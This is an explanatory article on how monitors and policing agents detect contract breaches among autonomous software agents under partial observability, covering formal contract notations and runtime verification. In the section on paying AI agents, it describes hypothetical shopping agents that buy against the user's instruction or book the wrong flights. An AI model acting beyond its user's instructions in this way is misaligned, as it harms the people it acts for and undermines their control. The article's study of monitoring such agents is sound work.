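# How Monitoring Agents Detect Contract Breaches Among Autonomous Software Agents Under Partial Observability

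## Contracts between software agents and the agents that police them

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues goals for a person or an organisation and chooses its own actions without step-by-step instructions. Researchers call a set of these agents in one environment a multi-agent system. The agents often belong to different owners, and they make contracts with one another that state what each agent must or must not do, under which conditions and by when. A clause that requires an agent to bring something about is an obligation, and one that forbids something is a prohibition. Researchers call both norms, whether or not they come from a contract. A breach occurs when an obligation is unfulfilled at its deadline or when something forbidden happens, regardless of who is to blame.

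A monitor is a program that takes in observations and reports whether a breach has occurred. A policing agent is a monitor that also seeks evidence, questions agents, and rules on breach and fault. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because neither can see everything the agents do in an open marketplace. If they could, both would have a fairly easy job.

Agents make contracts because one agent rarely has everything a customer wants. Patel, Teacy and colleagues, in *Monitoring, Policing and Trust for Grid-Based Virtual Organisations*, imagine a visitor to the 2012 Olympic Games who wants 50 minutes of entertainment and 100 text messages a month, as well as ten news updates, an hour of clips from the Games and ten ticket alerts a day. None of the five providers in the example can supply the whole package, and the entertainment alone takes two of them. So the providers pool their resources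 in a virtual organisation, a temporary alliance that deals with the customer as if it were a single company. Each member commits to a share of the work.

A member may later do better by dropping its share. *Policing Virtual Organizations* (Oren, Norman and colleagues, 2004) lists what a provider can do when a new request arrives. It can ignore the request, fulfil it alone, fulfil it through an alliance it already represents, try to form a new alliance, or break its existing commitments to free up resources. Breaking commitments pays when capacity is limited and the better offer comes second. Suppose a provider has promised all its video capacity to one client for £25, and another client offers £40. A program written to maximise its owner's profit will switch unless something makes switching costly. Providers in the paper's testbed allocated capacity with a constraint solver that maximised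 profit, and they dropped commitments freely because the team had not yet connected any penalties. This harms the marketplace even though it benefits the single provider, since few clients will use a marketplace where traders often fail to deliver.

Some failures are unrelated to a better offer, such as a video stream dropping below the promised frame rate or a network going down. A policing agent therefore has to find out who or what caused a breach, as well as whether one occurred.

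### Preventing breaches or detecting them

Designers can make agreements hold in two ways. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible. Enforcement leaves the action possible and relies on detecting and penalising breaches. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot, and remark that a constraint no agent can violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

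In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre model regimentation and enforcement as changes to a game. An agent chooses between a permitted move that earns it 0 and a forbidden move that earns it 1. Regimentation deletes the forbidden move. Enforcement keeps both moves but swaps their payoffs, so the agent can still violate the norm but would be irrational to do so. Regimentation is attractive because it is simple and predictable, and because agents cannot make the forbidden move even by mistake.

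Often, though, nobody can prevent a breach. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a norm that borrowers return library books within two weeks, which no librarian can make physically impossible to break. According to Noriega and colleagues, software can prevent breaches only inside the computer system. A bank's software can refuse to let an account go below zero, but it can't stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. A marketplace likewise can't stop a seller from taking the money and failing to ship. Contracts between agents mostly concern goods and services of this kind, so prevention covers only part of them.

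Prevention can also be impractical or block actions that should be allowed. Milosevic, Jøsang and colleagues (2002), in *Discretionary Enforcement of Electronic Contracts*, compare electronic contracts with traffic law. Nothing physically stops a driver from passing a red light, but the law penalises the driver afterwards. A barrier across the road would also stop a driver who may be right to pass the light because a passenger is dangerously ill. Yan et al. (2024) add that a central authority cannot practically control every agent in a large distributed system, and that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy. They favour letting agents supervise one another.

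Enforcement, however, depends on detection. The payoff swap in the game works because every violation is penalised. With a £40 penalty in its contract, the provider that gains £15 by switching clients would lose money if the marketplace detects half of all breaches, because the expected penalty is £20. If the marketplace detects only a quarter, the expected penalty falls to £10 and switching is profitable. A higher penalty could restore the deterrent, but Grossi and colleagues warn that after a violation with a very high penalty an agent has little reason to avoid further ones. They also warn against sanctions without cause, because norms stop motivating agents that are penalised even when they comply. When the enforcer is itself an agent, it may fail to punish or may punish the wrong party, so it needs norms of its own.

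### The CONOISE-G marketplace

Oren and colleagues designed their policing agent for CONOISE-G, a research project of the telecoms company BT and the universities of Aberdeen, Cardiff and Southampton. The project built a simulated marketplace in which service providers sell text messaging, news, streamed films and phone calls, and client agents buy them for users. A client sends its request to one provider, which becomes the manager of a virtual organisation. The manager finds possible partners through a yellow-pages agent and collects their bids. A quality agent rates the bids and a clearing agent picks the best combination. Because the manager's request to the bidders states minimum service levels, it also serves as a contract, and a provider that wins the work and delivers less is in breach.

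A monitoring agent collects sensor readings from the system and notifies agents that have subscribed to a given kind of event. A trust agent models how much the agents trust one another, which the clearing agent can weigh along with price. The policing agent does not act until it receives a complaint.

Suppose a client's messages go missing and it files a complaint. The policing agent obtains the contract and checks that it covers the disputed service. It then gathers evidence, which can include logs, reports from other agents, and whatever the accuser and the accused provide when questioned. It reports whether a breach occurred and which agent committed it. The ruling can trigger a sanction under the contract and is also added to the trust records, so a provider in breach is less likely to win future work.

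Patel and colleagues, describing a later version of the system, explain that the policing agent waits for a complaint because constant policing would not scale to a large open system. A separate component continuously compares readings from network sensors with the agreed service level. When a service falls short, the component alerts the manager, which can then replace the provider. The system misses any breach that no sensor measures and no agent complains about.

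CONOISE-G shows how one might organise policing, but it provides no evidence of how well that policing works. The 2004 paper presents only a design and contains no experiment on policing. The testbed was still fully observable at the time, the agents' contracts were only implicit in the way they formed alliances, and the one dispute in the paper is an invented example. Patel and colleagues did implement a prototype that re-forms an alliance after a provider fails, using simulated service levels, but they do not report how often the policing agent ruled correctly.

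The 2004 paper is more useful for how it divides the problem into what should have happened, what did happen, and how to combine conflicting evidence. In its example, client A complains that provider B failed to deliver a text message to C. The contract sets out what should have happened by requiring B to deliver 75% of A's messages. To learn what did happen, the policing agent must establish whether A sent the message and whether the network was down. It must then reach one ruling from conflicting evidence. A produces a log, B calls the log a forgery, and C confirms that it was expecting a reply from A but is unsure of the state of its phone when the message was sent.

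These questions are independent, since nobody may know whether a message arrived even when the clause is clear, and a full log doesn't settle what a vague clause requires. Oren and colleagues observe that many researchers of the time worked on the contract language and assumed that the monitor could see everything. Milosevic and colleagues point out that human arbitrators, by contrast, typically rule without first-hand access to the truth of what the parties tell them.

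### What a monitor sees and what it reports

The basic vocabulary for monitors comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. A trace is the sequence of states or actions that actually occurred. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. For contracts, the verdict can be breach, no breach, or undetermined. In practice a monitor often reads only observations, the part of the trace that reaches it through sensors, messages or logs.

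A simpler contract than the one above requires B to deliver each message within ten minutes of A sending it. In one possible trace, A sends a message at noon and B delivers it at 12:04. In another, A sends it at noon and B never delivers it. A monitor connected to both phones has full observability, because it observes every event relevant to the clause. At 12:03 its verdict is undetermined in both cases, because B still has time. It can report no breach in the first case at 12:04, and a breach in the second after 12:10. Leucker and Schallhart ask for this timing, in which a monitor withholds its verdict until no continuation of the trace could change it, then reports it immediately.

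If the monitor loses its connection to the receiving phone, it still sees A send the message and still has a clock, but it can't see whether anything arrived. This is partial observability, and the two traces now look the same. A monitor is sound if it never reports a breach that did not occur, and complete if it misses no breach. If this monitor reports a breach whenever ten minutes have passed, it is complete, because it catches every undelivered message, but it is not sound, because it also reports B for messages that arrived on time. A monitor that never reports a breach is trivially sound but useless. Answering "undetermined" is more accurate, though it still misses the breach. Waiting helped at 12:03 because the outcome was not yet settled. It may not help now, because the message has already either arrived on time or not, and the monitor couldn't see which.

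Parts of a trace go missing for ordinary reasons. Recording every event slows a program down, so some monitors only take samples. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues note in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the resulting gaps make the verdict uncertain. Records may also exist but be expensive to fetch. In the text-message dispute, B at first denies that A sent anything, and later explains that it had not checked its own logs because of the cost. When agents have different owners, the party under suspicion may also hold the best evidence.

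### AI agents that pay and book

AI agents now trade outside simulated marketplaces. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, which lets AI agents pay merchants for a user. A person must still approve every purchase, which is regimentation. Wagman expects users to approve the original instruction instead, because an agent that has to ask each time does little more than speed up checkout. If that happens, payments will depend on enforcement, and somebody will have to detect when an agent has departed from its instructions. Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent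 ordered. As Noriega and colleagues argue, the people whom agents represent in commerce bear the consequences.

These agents leave records, but the records have limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman notes that such a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly. The records are also scattered. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but together they don't link the charge to the task.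 The retailer may have received a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stayed inside the AI company's systems. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that banks, similarly, may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems. According to the article in Fortune, such a chain would need, among other things, records that reveal later tampering and a check before each action. The check would bring back some regimentation. The AI company would also turn the user's request into limits that other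 systems can enforce. For the shirt, the agent would have to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user would see and approve these limits before the agent started.

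## Writing a contract so that a program can recognise a breach

A program can check the limits on the shirt search because it can time 15 minutes and count purchases. If the user had asked only for something nice at a fair price, a monitor would have nothing definite to compare the agent's actions with. For it to be clear whether a contract has been breached, the contract has to specify who owes the duty and to whom, what triggers it, which state or action it requires or forbids, and by when. It should also set a sanction and specify where a monitor looks up the facts.

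The parties may disagree about the facts, so somebody has to certify them. *Institutional Reality and Norms*, by Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, describes an electronic institution, a software service that registers agents' contracts and monitors them. In its standard purchase contract, the vendor must deliver within 10 time units of the agreement, and the customer must pay within 30 units of the delivery. The institution records a delivery only if an accredited tracking agent reports it or if sender and receiver both confirm it, and it relies on a bank in the same way for payments. "Delivered" then means that the institution's records contain a delivery, which a program can look up. A mistaken report from the tracking agent will still lead to a wrong verdict.

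### Violation formulas

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, write an obligation as (c, O(φ), d). Once the condition c holds, φ must hold by the time the deadline d holds. A prohibition is (c, F(φ), d), although they use P where others use F. Once c holds, φ must stay false until d holds. A fourth element can specify the sanction.

Suppose a buyer's agent orders a market report from a seller's agent. After the buyer pays, the seller must deliver the report by step 5 of the marketplace's clock. The clause is (paid, O(delivered), step5). Alechina and colleagues give a formula that is true at exactly the step where an agent violates such an obligation:

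d ∧ ¬φ ∧ (c ∨ Y((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Y means "at the previous step", and A S B means that B was true at some step and A has been true ever since. The formula is true when the deadline has arrived, the report has not, and the buyer paid at this step or an earlier one, with no delivery or deadline in between.

If the buyer pays at step 2 and nothing arrives, the formula is false at steps 2, 3 and 4, because the deadline has not come, and true at step 5. If the report arrives at step 4 or 5, it is on time and the formula is never true.

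Suppose the seller must also keep the report exclusive for a while: (paid, F(resold), step5). The formula for a prohibition swaps the roles of φ and d at the front:

φ ∧ ¬d ∧ (c ∨ Y((¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)))

A resale at step 3 breaches the ban immediately, but a resale at step 5 does not, because the ban ends when the deadline is reached. Linington and Neal point out in *Using Policies in the Checking of Business to Business Contracts* that prohibitions are the easiest clauses to check, since one contrary observation proves a breach. To find that the seller broke its obligation, a monitor has to establish that the required action did not happen.

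The formulas are exact, but a drafter can still misuse them. "Paid" should be true only at the step when the money arrives, and "delivered" should stay true from the delivery onwards. If the two are reversed, a seller that delivers at step 4 will be in breach at step 5, because "paid" will still be true and create a new duty to deliver, while "delivered" will have lapsed. The clause also has a gap. If the buyer pays at step 6, step 5 has already passed, so the seller can't be in breach. Changing the deadline to "step 5 or later" is worse, because the seller would then be in breach as soon as the money arrived. The contract needs either a last date for payment or a deadline that runs from the payment.

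### The same clause in four notations

The tuple (paid, O(delivered), step5) omits the names of the parties, how duties are transferred, and what follows a breach. Researchers have developed fuller notations with different strengths.

Deontic logic is the logic of "ought". Its standard form has an operator O, where Oφ means that φ ought to be the case, but it has no agents and no time. Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2003), in *Formal Specification of Interaction in Agent Societies*, presented LCR, the Logic for Contract Representation, which works with branching time, where each moment has several possible futures, and includes an explicit notion of violation. In a closely related logic from Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, the clause becomes

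paid → O_seller(delivered ≤ step5)

where the arrow means "if ... then". A marker, Viol(seller), is true when the seller is in violation. On the simplest definition, the obligation holds if, in every future where step 5 arrives and the seller has not yet brought about delivery, Viol(seller) is true at that step. This has an odd consequence. If the seller is going to deliver in every future anyway, the condition is trivially met, so the seller counts as obliged to deliver merely because it will. Dignum and colleagues repair the definition by requiring the deadline to occur at some point and the marker to be true if, and only if, the seller has missed it.

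The notation can express duties, possible futures and the consequences of violations in a single language. But the deadline is only a condition that becomes true, so the logic cannot measure 36 hours by itself. Viol(seller) also doesn't identify the broken duty, which is a problem for contracts with repeated duties, such as monthly rent. Giving each obligation its own identifier would help, but it would hide logical connections between obligations. For example, a duty to pay a conference fee would no longer contradict a later ban on paying any conference fees.

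Commitments put the parties first. Udupi and Singh (2006), in *Contract Enactment in Virtual Organizations*, write a commitment as a debtor, a creditor, a condition, a context and an identifier:

C(seller, buyer, if paid then delivered by step 5, marketplace, 17)

The context is the organisation within which the parties deal. The debtor can discharge the commitment, cancel it or delegate it to another agent. The creditor or the context can assign it to someone else or release the debtor. This form suits contracts whose parties change, and a monitor can tell whose complaint to hear. But it has no separate place for a deadline or a sanction, so the drafter has to put the deadline inside the condition and write the sanction as a further commitment.

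The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a set of logical rules about how events start and end facts. The clause takes three rules:

- A payment starts the fact owes(seller, report).
- A delivery ends the fact owes(seller, report).
- The seller is in breach at step 5 if owes(seller, report) holds then and no delivery happens at that step.

In the event calculus, a fact persists until an event ends it, so a program can work out from a list of events who owes what at any step. Drafters can easily add amounts and clock times. But the calculus treats an obligation as a fact like any other, so the drafter has to supply every rule about what obligations imply. The program also treats any event missing from the list as not having happened, which is safe only if the list is complete. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rules similarly infer a violation when the deadline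 arrives with no record of fulfilment.

A finite-state machine is a diagram of states with arrows between them. The report clause needs four states: waiting, owing, fulfilled and breached. Payment moves the machine from waiting to owing, and delivery moves it from owing to fulfilled. If step 5 ends while the machine is still in owing, it moves to breached. Checking the clause this way is fast and unambiguous, and software can build the machine automatically. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write clauses for language-model agents in temporal logic and compile them into such machines. One of their clauses forbids refunds before approval and caps them at $42.

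A machine with a fixed number of states can't store a total that grows without limit, so Xiao and colleagues keep counts and sums in separate counters. A clause like the one that required B to deliver 75% of A's messages would need these counters. Plain machines also count steps rather than hours, and *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024) notes that real-time deadlines may not fit easily into discrete steps. *Timed contract automata* add such deadlines. The diagram also doesn't show to whom the seller owes the report unless the drafter adds labels.

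### Deliver, and if you do not, refund

Many contracts contain duties that apply only after a breach. Suppose the seller must refund the price if it fails to deliver, and should keep the money if it delivers. Philosophers call the refund a contrary-to-duty obligation, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations cause trouble for standard deontic logic. A natural formalisation, for a seller that has failed to deliver, is:

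1. O(deliver)
2. O(deliver → ¬refund)
3. ¬deliver → O(refund)
4. ¬deliver

In standard deontic logic, if p ought to be the case, and it ought to be the case that p implies q, then q ought to be the case. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O(¬refund), meaning that the seller ought not to refund. Lines 3 and 4 give O(refund). The logic also rules out that something ought both to be and not to be, so the four lines contradict each other, even though any trader would understand the contract. A program that reasons from a contradiction can derive any conclusion, including that the buyer is in breach.

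Moving the "ought" in line 3 to the front, as in O(¬deliver → refund), would make the refund clause redundant, and line 4 could no longer trigger a duty to refund. The clause would be redundant because "if not deliver, then refund" is logically the same as "deliver or refund", which already follows from the duty to deliver. By the same reasoning, O(deliver) also implies that the seller ought to keep the money if it does not deliver. This happens because Oφ means that φ is true in every ideal world. The seller delivers in all of those worlds, so they don't determine what a seller should do if it fails to deliver.

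Violation markers solve this by letting a breach trigger another clause. Let v be the violation formula of the delivery clause. The refund clause is then (v, O(refunded), step8). If the report is missing at step 5, v becomes true and the seller has until step 8 to refund. Otherwise, v never becomes true and the seller has no duty to refund. *Deontics and Time in Contracts* (Watt et al.) describes L4, a contract programming language that builds this into its syntax. A rule in L4 can have a "hence" clause, which names the rules that start when an agent fulfils it, and a "lest" clause, which names the rules that start when an agent violates it.

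The drafter still has to decide whether the delivery duty ends at its deadline. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is pointless to submit late, with a traffic fine, which the driver still owes after the due date. If the duty to deliver also continues after step 5, the seller could owe both the report and the refund.

Some contract logics instead put the two duties in a single reparation chain, deliver ⊗ refund. The duty to refund arises only when the seller has violated the duty to deliver. A seller that then refunds on time has repaired the breach, while a seller that does neither has violated the whole chain. A monitor can therefore distinguish a repaired breach from an unrepaired one.

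An automatic refund may not suit a buyer who would rather have the report a day late. *Monitoring Cooperative Business Contracts in an Institutional Environment* therefore distinguishes a missed deadline from a violated obligation. When the deadline passes, the buyer gains the right to react, but the obligation is not yet violated. A monitor can still report the missed deadline as a definite event and let the buyer decide how to respond.

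### Clauses that are hard to formalise

A monitor cannot detect a breach of a duty that has no deadline. If the contract requires the seller to deliver "eventually", no finite record can show a breach, because the seller may still deliver. Xiao and colleagues treat any duty still pending when an agent's session ends as a failure, but a marketplace that never closes has no such end point. Linington and Neal consider it extremely difficult to judge from observation whether somebody acted as soon as was reasonably possible. A default deadline is a practical solution when the parties leave one out, much as contract law supplies default terms.

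A group obligation needs a debtor, meaning a party that owes it. Udupi and Singh treat a virtual organisation as an agent, so it can owe a service to a customer and delegate parts of it to its members. If the organisation promises 50 minutes of entertainment and supplies 40, it is in breach. Whether a member is also in breach depends on what that member committed to. If the contract only requires two providers to supply 50 minutes between them, a monitor can detect a shortfall but has no basis for attributing it to either provider.

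Delegation raises a similar question. Suppose the seller hires a subcontractor, who delivers the report on time. For Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, the seller has fulfilled its duty, because the obligation requires only that the report be delivered, no matter by whom. If the subcontractor fails, the seller is still responsible. In Udupi and Singh's model, the subcontractor becomes the new debtor, but the seller keeps a trace of the commitment so that it can respond to problems. Dignum and colleagues can also make the duty personal, so that only the seller's own action counts. In their example, an author promises to write the introduction to a paper, but a co-author ends up writing it. A buyer paying for a particular analyst's judgement needs the duty to be personal, but it hardly matters who delivers a text message.

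A monitor can handle excuses if the contract lists them. Udupi and Singh mention a factory burning down, a jump in oil prices and a legal ban on shipping medicines across a border. In their model, the context can release the debtor in such cases. A drafter could also write an excuse into the clause itself, as in (paid, O(delivered ∨ outage), step5), but then a brief outage at step 3 would satisfy the clause and free the seller from delivering at all. Xiao and colleagues keep conditions on the environment separate from the agent's duties. If the contract assumes a working network and the network fails for good, their monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. A force majeure clause that covers any event outside a party's reasonable control is harder to check, because "reasonable" is vague.

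Vague terms are the hardest to write in a form that a program can check. Alechina and colleagues discuss a university rule that lecturers must return proper feedback by a deadline. A program can't easily tell whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assignment. Similarly, a contract for a report of "adequate quality" could require 20 pages and a section on each of ten named companies. The seller could meet both requirements with padding, so the buyer has agreed to a weaker clause. Alternatively, the parties could name an appraiser and agree that the report is adequate if the appraiser accepts it. A program can then check the clause exactly, because a person or another agent judges the quality.

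### From contract text to formal clauses

Oren and colleagues complained in 2004 that no formal language could handle many features of even fairly simple real contracts. They wanted a language that gave a precise logical meaning to deadlines, service levels, sanctions, group responsibility and the transfer of norms between agents. LCR did not meet their requirements, and the informal languages of the time lacked a precise meaning, so it was hard to tell when an agent had failed in its duties. They planned to create their own language.

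The choice of languages has improved a good deal since then. Besides L4 and timed contract automata, there is CL, a logic based on concepts from legal contracts, which Prisacariu and Schneider present in *A Dynamic Deontic Logic for Complex Contracts*. Most items on the 2004 list now have a formal treatment, although the treatments are spread over several languages. The main obstacle is now translating legal text into a formal language. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives anecdotal figures suggesting that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of legal text a day.

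Language models are much faster, but early results showed that they need guidance. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) had ChatGPT write contracts in a formal language called Symboleo and weighted its errors by severity. The weighted total fell from 177 when ChatGPT was given neither grammar rules nor examples to 64 when it was given three examples.

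Horner and colleagues tested several models on the complaint-handling rules in an Australian telecommunications code. The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but they were less reliable on whole rules, which also include the conditions. A fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of the best configurations, produced 45 rules, and 36 of them fully matched one of the experts' 52. Some of the models' other rules were defensible readings that the experts had left out. Experts also disagree with one another. In an experiment the paper cites, three experienced coders independently formalised the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, and only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Two agents that each translate a contract privately may therefore end up with different contracts, so agreeing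 on the formal version when they sign would be safer.

*PolicyKG* (2026) reports 86.9% accuracy in classifying clauses in institutional policies as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. The model misclassified 22 of 75 permissions as obligations, which the paper attributes to the ambiguity of the word "may". A monitor that relied on those misclassified clauses would report a breach when an agent declined to do something optional.

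Exceptions cause a subtler error. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on legal provisions and company policies with nested exceptions. Performance dropped sharply as the nesting got deeper, even for texts of similar length. The models often found the right words but attached them to the wrong part of the rule. Suppose a contract excuses the seller if the network is down, unless the seller caused the outage. A translation that drops the whole exception will put the seller in breach even when it didn't cause the outage, and one that drops only the "unless" clause will excuse the seller even when it did. Neither translation looks wrong on a quick reading. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three of the four accepted machine translations turned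 out to contain silent errors of meaning. In another example from that paper, the rules were right but the tests were wrong.

Results are far better when the contract is explicit and the formal language is narrow. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models negotiate supply contracts in ordinary English. Another model call then translated the agreements into prices, delivery and payment schedules, and up to four kinds of contingency clause. A manual check found all 159 translations correct. But the negotiators had to state the core terms explicitly and did not add contingencies unless prompted, so the contracts contained few of the exceptions that cause models to make errors elsewhere. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports similar results for a simplified insurance policy. Given a list of the facts that any claim would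 contain, three of four models produced programs that answered all nine test questions correctly in each of five attempts.

A program can also apply a good translation repeatedly without rereading the contract. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, translated four commercial agreements once into graphs of logical rules and then tested them on 400 simulated events. Their system, a product of their company Delos AI, was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 58% to 83% for models that reread the contract for each event. The gap was widest on a transport agreement with 76 decision states, where the system scored 98% and the best of the other models scored 46%. When those models erred, they tended to apply the right calculation to the wrong case, such as charging one weight class at another's rate, and they rarely got the arithmetic wrong. The test involved prices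 and insurance coverage more than breaches, but a monitor also has to match facts to the right clause.

Xiao and colleagues came closer to breach detection by using a language model to turn customer-service procedures into formal clauses and a monitor to block any action that violated them. The share of forbidden tasks that agents correctly refused or failed to complete rose from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. For a different set of customer-service policies, they formalised the 37 rules that a program could check from the names, inputs and order of an agent's actions. They left out the rules that depended on facts in the company's database, which the monitor could not see.

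## Deciding on a breach when everything can be observed

If a monitor receives a complete and truthful record of everything that happens in the marketplace, Oren and colleagues explain, it can find a breach by reading the contract, matching each clause to the relevant part of the environment, and checking whether that part is in a permitted state. They call this "a reasonably simple task", though not a trivial one. For a clause with a condition and a deadline, the check takes a few lines of code.

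### Checking an obligation with one flag

The violation formula for an obligation refers back to earlier steps, which might suggest that a monitor has to store the whole trace. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that gets the same answer without doing so. It reads the trace one state at a time and keeps a single flag, which is on while the agent owes something. For an obligation (c, O(φ), d), it works like this:

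1. Start with the flag off.
2. Read the next state. If c is true, switch the flag on.
3. If the flag is on, d is true and φ is false, report a breach and stop.
4. If the flag is on and φ is true, switch the flag off.
5. Return to line 2. If no states are left, report that no breach has occurred.

Line 2 sets a flag that keeps the duty active after the payment that triggered it, because "paid" is true only at the step when the money arrives. Line 3 checks the deadline and the delivery in the same state, so a report that arrives exactly at the deadline is on time. Line 4 ends the duty once the seller has performed it. If neither the deadline nor the report has arrived, the flag stays on and the monitor moves to the next state.

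The table shows how the algorithm processes two traces for the clause (paid, O(delivered), step5). The buyer pays at step 2 in both. The seller delivers at step 4 in the first trace and never delivers in the second.

| Step | True in the first trace | Flag | True in the second trace | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | off | – | off |
| 2 | paid | on | paid | on |
| 3 | – | on | – | on |
| 4 | delivered | off | – | on |
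| 5 | delivered, step5 | off | step5 | on: breach |

In the first trace, the flag is already off when the deadline arrives, so line 3 does not apply. In the second, the flag is still on at step 5 and the report is missing, so the monitor declares a breach. For a prohibition, φ and d swap places in lines 3 and 4, and the flag is on while the prohibition is in force.

The monitor reads each state once and checks at most three conditions, c, φ and d. A trace that is twice as long therefore takes twice as long to check (linear time). Memory use stays constant however long the marketplace runs, because the monitor needs only the flag and the current state. Checking an arbitrary formula about the past also takes linear time, but needs memory that grows with the formula's length. Alechina and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much in practice.

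However, a single flag can't count outstanding orders. If the buyer pays for two reports and the seller delivers only one, that delivery turns the flag off and the monitor misses the undelivered report. A marketplace with many orders needs a separate flag for each.

### Transition networks and trusted observers

In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks each order separately. It represents every clause as a transition network, a diagram with five states: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. The network resembles the finite-state machine for the report clause, except that all clauses share the same five states and differ only in their arrow labels.

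When a buyer pays for a report, the monitor copies the abstract network and fills in the details of the order. The copy moves to activated and then to not violated, because the seller still has time to deliver. If the seller delivers, the copy expires and the monitor records the duty as fulfilled. If the deadline passes first, the copy moves to violated and then to expired. For a continuing duty, such as driving on the left, the copy can switch between violated and not violated each time the driver changes sides.

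The monitor has to check for a violation before it checks whether a duty has expired. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic warden who finds an illegally parked car must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving. If the warden leaves without doing either, the duty is violated and expires at the same moment. A monitor that checked for expiry first would go straight from "not violated" to "expired" and record the duty as fulfilled.

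The monitor gets its facts from observers, such as a bank or a website. The label on each arrow names the observer responsible for that fact. The parties agree beforehand which observations count as fulfilment or violation and whom they trust to report them. Suppose a company's finance department owes a supplier money. If a message from the department counts as payment, the department can send the message and keep the money. If the supplier reports whether the money has arrived, it can keep quiet after being paid and get the department penalised. A report from the bank avoids both problems, as long as both parties trust the bank. Observers can have interests of their own, so Modgil and colleagues suggest placing them under obligations too. Their example is PayPal, which eBay then owned, acting as an observer for trades on eBay.

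### The aerospace case study

In the monitor's main trial, described in *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (2009), Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues simulated a site that repairs aircraft engines for an engine manufacturer. The site had to repair an engine within seven days of a request. It could order parts from two suppliers, but the contract prohibited it from using a third.

In one scenario, the first supplier offered an acceptable delivery time and won the order, but missed its deadline. On the eighth day no message had arrived to say that the repair was finished, and the monitor reported a breach by the service site. At first it could explain the breach only by listing the repair request, the order for the part and the missed deadline. The list left out the delivery time the supplier had promised, so nobody could tell whether the site had chosen its supplier sensibly.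 The team then added networks for events that the contract did not regulate, such as bids and deliveries, and used them only to explain breaches.

In the other scenario, the first supplier was too slow and the second had run out of stock, so the ban on the third made it impossible to finish the repair on time. The designers learned from the explanation that they could relax the ban when no other supplier was available. In a real dispute, the explanation would also help to show that the site had not simply neglected the repair.

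Modgil and colleagues later ran four scenarios on a prototype in which a minute stood for a day. A repair request arrived at 13:00. In one run, the site sent a message at 13:04 to report that it had finished, and the monitor recorded the duty as fulfilled. In another, no message had arrived by 13:08, and the monitor recorded a violation. The other two runs involved a forbidden order for parts and a permitted one.

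These trials show that the networks reach the right states when the input is complete. The 2009 paper explicitly assumes a completely observable environment, and the prototype's observer passed on every message, so neither tested how the monitor handles lost or false reports. The prototype also had a flaw that complete observation doesn't fix. It accepted a message from the service site as proof of the repair, so the site could escape a penalty by sending the message without repairing anything. Modgil and colleagues acknowledge that this choice was "unwise".

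### When the future is still open

At step 3 of the second trace in the table, the monitor has seen everything so far, but its verdict is undetermined because the seller still has time, as B did with the text message at 12:03. Answering "no breach" would be misleading, because the monitor would give the same answer for a seller that had already delivered.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three truth values. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a standard language for describing sequences of events. Let u be the trace so far. A clause is

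- true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies it,
- false if no infinite continuation of u satisfies it, and
- inconclusive otherwise.

For a contract, a true verdict means no breach, a false verdict means a breach, and the third verdict means the outcome is still undetermined. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) proves that no later event can overturn a true or false verdict. The marketplace can therefore penalize a breach immediately, and the monitor can stop watching an order once it reaches either verdict.

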